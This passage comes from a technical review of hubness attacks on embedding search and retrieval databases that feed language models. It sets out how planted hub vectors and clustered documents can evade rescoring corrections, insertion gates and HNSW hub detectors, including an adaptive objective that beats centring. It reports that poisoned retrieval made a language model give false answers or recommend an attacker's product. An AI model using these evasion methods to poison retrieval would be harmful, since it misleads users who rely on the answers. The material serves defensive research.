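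Habler and colleagues tested their own detector, and Cisco has a commercial interest in it. In the company's announcement, Chang, Habler and Narajala describe the work as the technical foundation for part of its AI Defense product. The hubs also came from an oblivious attack, one that did not use the detector's signals. Cisco has published the code and the benchmark scripts, so other researchers can repeat the tests with an attack that uses those signals.

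### The errors of rescoring and removal

Rescoring and removal can fail in different ways even when they use the same hit counts. A rescored hub can still be retrieved despite its penalty if its lead in similarity is large enough. Removal deletes a hub whose hit count is above the threshold, however large its lead, and otherwise leaves its scores unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues' hubs include an example of each case. Querybank normalisation left the hubs aimed at a cluster of captions almost fully effective. These hubs ranked first for about 2,150 captions on average, whereas the strongest natural hub ranked first for 102. A filter that counted first places on the raw similarities, with a threshold anywhere between those two figures, would therefore have deleted a typical planted hub of this kind and spared every natural one. The hubs aimed at a single word ranked first for only about 50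 captions on average, so the same filter would have missed a typical one, whereas querybank normalisation at least weakened them.

Rescoring and removal also differ in how their mistakes affect genuine items. With rescoring, a popular passage may slip from second to fourth place for many queries but remain easy to find. Removal affects only a few items, but no query can then retrieve them. If a filter deleted the photograph that is the strongest natural hub in MS COCO, about a hundred captions would lose a wrong first result, but the five captions that describe the photograph would lose their only correct result. In a company's document store, a filter could delete the holiday policy that half the staff search for.

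The filter's R@10 of about 95% doesn't show which kind of passage it deleted. Users would benefit if the missing 5% were mostly boilerplate, but the filter would do more harm than the figure suggests if they were mostly passages that answer many different questions. Counting the labelled answers among the deleted vectors would show which is the case.

An operator can avoid some of this harm by not deleting flagged items immediately. Habler and colleagues suggest quarantining them or subtracting a penalty from their scores, and Chang and colleagues recommend scanning them for malicious content. Unlike CL2, a penalty applied only to flagged items leaves the rest of the ranking intact, and a document flagged by mistake drops in rank but can still be found. A content scan can help distinguish a holiday policy from a planted instruction when both attract the same number of queries, which hit counts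 can't do. But the scan covers only flagged items, so it would miss a hub aimed at the centre of users' questions if the detector's test searches used only stored documents.

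## Attackers who know the correction

Most of the attacks on image and text search described so far were not designed to get past a particular defence. An attacker who knows the correction can keep changing the attack until it works, so a defence that stops the original attack may still fail against an adaptive one. A search of arXiv found no adaptive test of CSLS, the inverted softmax or querybank normalisation, though one may exist elsewhere. For these corrections, the evidence about informed attackers comes from the formulas and from adaptive attacks on related defences.

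### What an adaptive test requires

The demand for adaptive tests comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a neural network misclassify them. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks that worked around it defeated six completely and one partly. Researchers who proposed later defences often tried adaptive tests, but in 2020 Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still broke 13 published defences by designing an attack for each one.

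Zhang and colleagues give a small example from image search. JPEG compression, blurring and similar transformations can disturb the pixel changes that make a picture a hub. When the attacker applied the same transformations while building the hub, the picture still ranked first for 24.6% of MS COCO captions.

For a hubness correction, an adaptive test should meet four conditions:

1. The attacker knows the formula, its settings and the query bank. Zhang and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs' principle, that security should not depend on keeping the system secret.
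2. The attack tries to improve the hub's corrected score or rank, not just its raw similarity.
3. The tester checks that the search for a hub works. Extra knowledge shouldn't make an attack less successful, and an attack with no limit on its changes should nearly always succeed.
4. The queries that measure success are different from those in the bank and those that the attacker used.

The music-recommender test meets the first two conditions but not the third. Hoedt and colleagues removed the penalty on noise and let each audio sample change by up to ten times as much as in the original attack, but the search succeeded for only 5.7% of songs.

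### What attackers knew in the published tests

Three studies add evidence about defences that block or detect planted items. *When Global Gating Is Enough* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) tests a gate that checks each document before it enters a database. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) then attacks the same gate with groups of documents. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (Chen, Wang and Zhang, 2026) attacks databases that use HNSW, a common approximate index that finds neighbours by following links between similar items.

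| Study | Defence | What the attacker knew | Optimised against the defence? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoedt and colleagues | Mutual proximity | The recommender, its songs and the correction | Yes in two versions; the third only changed when to stop | 0.4% to 5.7% of songs became hubs, against 44.1% undefended |
| Zhang and colleagues | Querybank normalisation | The embedding model and sample queries | No | Universal hub's R@1 fell to 0.0%; cluster-based hubs kept 95.3% |
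| Zhang and colleagues | Nearest neighbour normalisation | The same | No | Universal hub's R@10 was 45.2% |
| Freiberger and colleagues | Shift that halves the modality gap | The shifted model, or only its scores | Yes | New images outscored 38.6% to 63.2% of correct ones |
| Li and colleagues | Z-scores, CL2 and noHub | The stored vectors | No | MO@10 ranged from 0.7% to 83.1% |
| Li and colleagues | Hit-count filter | The stored vectors, or only public queries | No | MO@10 was at most 7.1% in the first case and up to 91.9% in the second |
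| Habler and colleagues | Detector with several signals | The embedding model and sample queries | No | Found 9 of 10 universal hubs in each image collection with ten alerts |
| Pathak and Sharma | Gate | The defence, but with separate queries | In part | Gate caught all universal hubs and most effective subject hubs |
| Pathak and Sharma | Gate, then checks on groups | The model, the gate and its query bank | Yes | Ten documents took all ten places, or 4.5 with the group checks |
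| Chen and colleagues | Hit counts and link counts | Only that the index was HNSW | No | Detector flagged none of the planted documents |

Only Hoedt and colleagues optimised an attack against a method designed as a hubness correction. The cluster-based hubs beat querybank normalisation without being adapted to it, so an adaptive attack could only weaken that defence further. Zhang and colleagues expect an adaptive attacker to do better against the faster correction too, but leave testing this to future work.

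The gate test is harder to classify. Pathak and Sharma write that its attacker knows the defence, but in their second paper they call the same attacks non-adaptive. The attack on single subjects did penalise a hub for attracting queries outside the subject, which would help the hub avoid the gate.

### How an attacker could adapt to a query bank

An attacker could adapt to any correction in the common form by changing what the search maximises. The new objective would be

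average similarity to the target queries − w × A(h)

where w is the correction's weight and A(h) is the hub's general attraction. If the correction uses a plain average, as centring does, the objective equals h · (c_T − w c_B), where c_T is the average target query vector and c_B the average bank vector. The best hub then points along c_T − w c_B instead of c_T, which takes one extra subtraction in Zhang and colleagues' method.

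Suppose the target queries have an average similarity of 0.5 to one another, and that the bank queries have one of 0.219 both to the target queries and to one another. With w = 1, the best possible vectors would score as follows:

| Hub aimed at | Similarity to target queries | Average similarity to the bank | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| c_T (oblivious) | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| c_T − c_B (adaptive) | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.53 |

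With ImageBind's averages, the right photo scores about 0.30. Both hubs score higher, the unadapted one by 0.10 and the one adapted to the correction by 0.23. A real picture would score somewhat lower than either vector.

Habler and colleagues used a similar penalty to make their subject-specific hubs narrower, subtracting similarity to queries on other subjects. They didn't test these hubs against rescoring.

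The inverted softmax at a high β leaves an attacker less room to adapt, because a hub's general attraction depends mostly on the bank queries closest to it. If those queries are about the target subject, moving the hub away from them also moves it away from what users type. But the formula is smooth, so an attacker could follow its gradient.

An attacker could also exploit the dynamic rule in querybank normalisation, which leaves some searches uncorrected. An attacker who knows the bank could design a hub that never ranks first for a bank query but does rank first for users' queries unlike those in the bank.

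### Queries missing from the bank

Researchers have measured this weakness for removal and gating, but for rescoring it follows from the formulas and no test has isolated it. Li and colleagues' filter missed vectors planted near users' questions because its test searches started from stored documents. Pathak and Sharma's gate had a similar gap. Research papers on COVID-19 supplied about a third of its 100,000 documents but only 50 of its 10,200 queries, so a hub could take over searches on that subject undetected.

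A defender can balance the bank by subject, giving rare subjects more queries than their share of real searches. The extra comparisons take little compute, but someone has to decide what the subjects are. In tests without an attacker, Pan and colleagues found that their second bank brought the bank's distribution closer to the target data. Balancing the bank by subject would move its distribution further from real searches, which could make ordinary results worse.

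Keeping the bank secret would stop an attacker from checking a hub against the exact queries in it, but the gate test suggests that this protection is limited. In that test, the attacker and the defender used separate queries drawn from the same collections, and the gate still recognised most hubs. If the two samples are similar enough for that, an attacker can also estimate the penalties from their own sample.

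Changing the bank helps more against a hub that depends on a subject being missing from one sample. A random bank of 5,000 queries usually misses a subject that accounts for one search in 100,000, but a bank redrawn every week would include it in two or three weeks a year. The defender could keep the highest penalty each item has received, so that the hub would stay penalised after one such week. That would also preserve unusually high penalties for genuine items, and the rankings would shift with every new bank.

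### A narrow subject

Zhang and colleagues measured this weakness in querybank normalisation, even when the attack did not account for the correction. The gate did much better against hubs aimed at one subject, because it uses a threshold and does not depend on how far the hub leads in similarity.

For each bank query, the gate stores the similarity of the tenth-best document. It then counts how many top-ten lists a new document would enter by exceeding these values. Pathak and Sharma set the limit at about four lists out of 5,571, so that the gate flagged 1% of a sample of ordinary documents.

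They then made the hubs quieter by raising the penalty on queries outside the subject:

| Penalty | Target queries that retrieved the hub | Hubs caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 92.5% |
| 8 | 7% | 35.5% |

A hub could escape the gate, but usually only after losing most of its target queries. Pathak and Sharma attribute this to the shape of the embedding space, in which most subjects lie partly in the same direction as the average query, so a document that attracts queries on one subject also attracts queries on others. The COVID-19 papers were an exception, as was the embedding model E5-large, with which the gate caught only 58% of subject hubs.

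Hubs made from real text were also harder to catch than freely chosen vectors. When the attack replaced words in a text to move its embedding towards the chosen vector, the gate caught 91% of the hubs on average over five runs, and 79% in the worst run.

The gate holds back useful documents. It flagged 86.2% of the 1,000 strongest natural hubs, compared with 1.2% of random documents. Since natural hubs make up 1% of the collection, they probably account for about 70% of the false alarms among random documents. Lowering the scores of flagged documents instead of holding them back would reduce the harm.

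Defenders could also scan each domain separately, though results have differed. Scanning by domain recovered all the targeted hubs in Habler and colleagues' test, but Pathak and Sharma found no reliable improvement from setting a separate limit for each topic. The results differ because Habler and colleagues' test allowed only ten alerts, which harmless popular items used up when domains weren't scanned separately, whereas Pathak and Sharma's gate can flag any number of documents.

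Separate limits can also raise false alarms. With the small embedding model MiniLM, the per-topic gate flagged 33% of a set of genuine overview documents.

### The interval between updates

The formula for querybank normalisation implies that a new hub has an advantage until the next update, but no published test measures that advantage. The gate makes the same comparisons with a bank as the correction does, so its timings indicate roughly how long it would take to compute the correction before an item becomes searchable. On a laptop, adding a document took 29.3 milliseconds, most of it for computing the embedding. The check and the update of the stored values took 0.9 milliseconds, or about 3%. Using an approximate index instead of exact search changed 1.2% of the gate's decisions, none of them about planted hubs.

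Checking at insertion doesn't remove every delay. The bank still goes out of date, and checks that compare several uploads can't finish until all of them have arrived. The system can hold the first documents back, which delays genuine uploads, or publish them and risk having to withdraw them later.

### Influence spread over many items

The limits derived earlier on corrected scores apply to each item separately. Under the inverted softmax, an item's scores over the bank add up to 1, so an attacker with ten items has a total of 10. The attacker can also lower each hub's penalty by dividing a subject among several hubs, so that each matches fewer bank queries. At β = 20, a hub that matches one bank query has a penalty up to 0.16 lower than one that matches 25.

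In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma measured a related attack on their gate. The attacker surrounds one chosen query with documents that each attract too few other queries to be flagged, so none of them needs to be a hub.

The attacker first tried a single vector identical to the target query, which the gate admitted for 50.6% of queries. For the rest, the attacker subtracted a small multiple of the average query direction, the same adjustment that defeats centring. The resulting vector typically still had a similarity of 0.986 to the target.

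They then planted ten vectors around this point, each at a distance δ from it in a random direction. On average, these vectors took 9.96 of the top ten places. Ten ordinary text documents that repeated the question and added a false answer also passed the gate and filled the top ten. A language model then gave the false answer for 88% of the targets, and for none without the attack.

Such a group is easy to spot when its documents are nearly identical. Pathak and Sharma added two checks, one for uploads that resemble one another and one for uploads that attract the same bank queries. The attacker responded by increasing δ. In 1,024 dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular, so a planted vector's similarity to the target is about 1/√(1 + δ²), while two planted vectors have a similarity of only 1/(1 + δ²). The documents therefore move apart from one another faster than they move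 away from the target:

| δ | Similarity to the target | Similarity to one another | Places taken despite all checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.0 |
| 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 4.1 |
| 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 4.6 |
| 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 3.1 |

The last column comes from one run. Over five runs, the attacker's best choice averaged 4.5 places. A genuine document needed a similarity of about 0.68 to reach the top ten, which explains why the attack weakened at δ = 1. On a collection of general web text, the best attack kept 7.8 places.

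The checks are also weaker when the database is split across several machines. If each machine holds only one of the ten documents, none of them can detect the group.

### The claimed limit on checks at insertion

Pathak and Sharma claim that no check at insertion can reliably separate such an attack from a genuine upload on a specialist subject. Their proposition covers any rule that decides from the uploaded vectors and a fixed query bank. It assumes that the rule doesn't know who sent the documents or what users will search for, and that the attack and the genuine upload contain the same number of documents. It states that

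share of attacks caught − share of genuine uploads flagged ≤ TV

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between an event's probability under the distribution of attack groups and its probability under the distribution of genuine groups. Flagging a group is an event, so the probabilities of flagging an attack group and a genuine group can't differ by more than TV.

The inequality is sound, but it sets a severe limit only if TV is close to zero. Pathak and Sharma support that condition with an experiment, not a proof. They trained a classifier on thousands of groups, using measures of how the vectors were arranged and where they lay relative to the bank. The classifier separated attacks from ordinary uploads perfectly (AUC 1.00), but it did no better than chance (AUC 0.46) when the genuine documents had been moved to the same kind of location as the attack.

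A classifier's failure can't prove that TV is small, since a better one might succeed. The comparison also depends on how often genuine uploads land in such places. With a limit of 1% false alarms, the classifier caught 4.2% of attacks and flagged 3.8% of the relocated uploads. If it flagged no other genuine uploads, about a quarter of the genuine uploads in the test were relocated ones. If fewer than one genuine upload in 100 landed there, an operator could flag every upload that did, catch nearly every attack and stay within the same limit. An operator could check the logs of a working database to see which case is more realistic.

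### Whether the limit reaches rescoring

The proposition formally covers only decisions to flag an upload, and Pathak and Sharma didn't test any rescoring method, but the argument extends to rescoring. With a fixed bank and a given query, an upload affects the rescored ranking only through its vectors. If the vectors of planted and genuine documents have nearly the same distribution, a correction can't push planted documents out of the results much more often than it pushes out genuine ones. A bank refreshed from later searches is an exception, because it contains some information about demand.

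The survival condition gives a more concrete reason for doubt. The planted vectors had a similarity of about 0.98 to the target, which is 0.30 higher than that of the tenth-best genuine document. CSLS gives general attraction a weight of ½, so it would take a difference of 0.60 in general attraction to cancel that lead. Two random queries have an average similarity of 0.416 in this model, so a difference that large is unlikely.

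The inverted softmax would need a difference in general attraction of only 0.30. If the bank contained the target query itself, a high β would give the planted document a general attraction of about 0.98 and the genuine one at least 0.68, so the genuine document would at best roughly tie with the planted one. If the bank contained nothing close to the target, the planted documents would probably keep their ranks.

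### A topic-level attack on HNSW

Chen and colleagues spread 40 or 60 documents over a whole subject instead of surrounding one query. Some documents each match one group of likely questions. The others, which they call Hubs, share vocabulary with the whole set and help a search of the index move from one planted document to the next. Despite the name, these documents aren't retrieved for unusually many queries.

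When an attacker planted 40 documents among 2 million Wikipedia texts, at least one reached the top five results for 72.5% of unseen questions on the subject. Llama 3.1-8B recommended the attacker's chosen product or method in 29.5% of its answers.

To detect hubs, Chen and colleagues counted how often each document appeared among sampled nearest neighbours and how many links led to it in the index. They set the thresholds to flag about 1% of genuine documents. Neither measure flagged any planted documents, although the attack wasn't designed to avoid them. The study didn't test a rescoring correction or a scan limited to documents on the subject, where the planted documents' counts might stand out more.

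A defender would have to find most of the planted documents. After Chen and colleagues removed half of the 40 at random, the remaining 20 still reached the top five for 60.8% of questions.

### Using sources and demand

The claimed limit does not cover information about who uploaded a document. But a rule that accepts only trusted sources is hard to apply where anyone can contribute. Pathak and Sharma calculate that an operator would have to trust 99% of genuine sources to keep false alarms at 1%.

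They also built a detector that monitors searches after the upload and flags results dominated by new documents that hardly any other query retrieves. A genuine upload on a new subject should appear in many different searches, while their attack appears only in the one it targets. The detector caught all 300 attacks with a 1% false alarm rate. It needs search logs and upload times, and it can act only once people have started searching.

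The attack in this test was oblivious, meaning it wasn't designed to avoid the detector. Pathak and Sharma suggest several ways to avoid it, such as uploading documents slowly enough that they no longer count as new, or targeting popular questions. An attacker could also send searches to create false demand, but Pathak and Sharma don't measure how many searches that would take.
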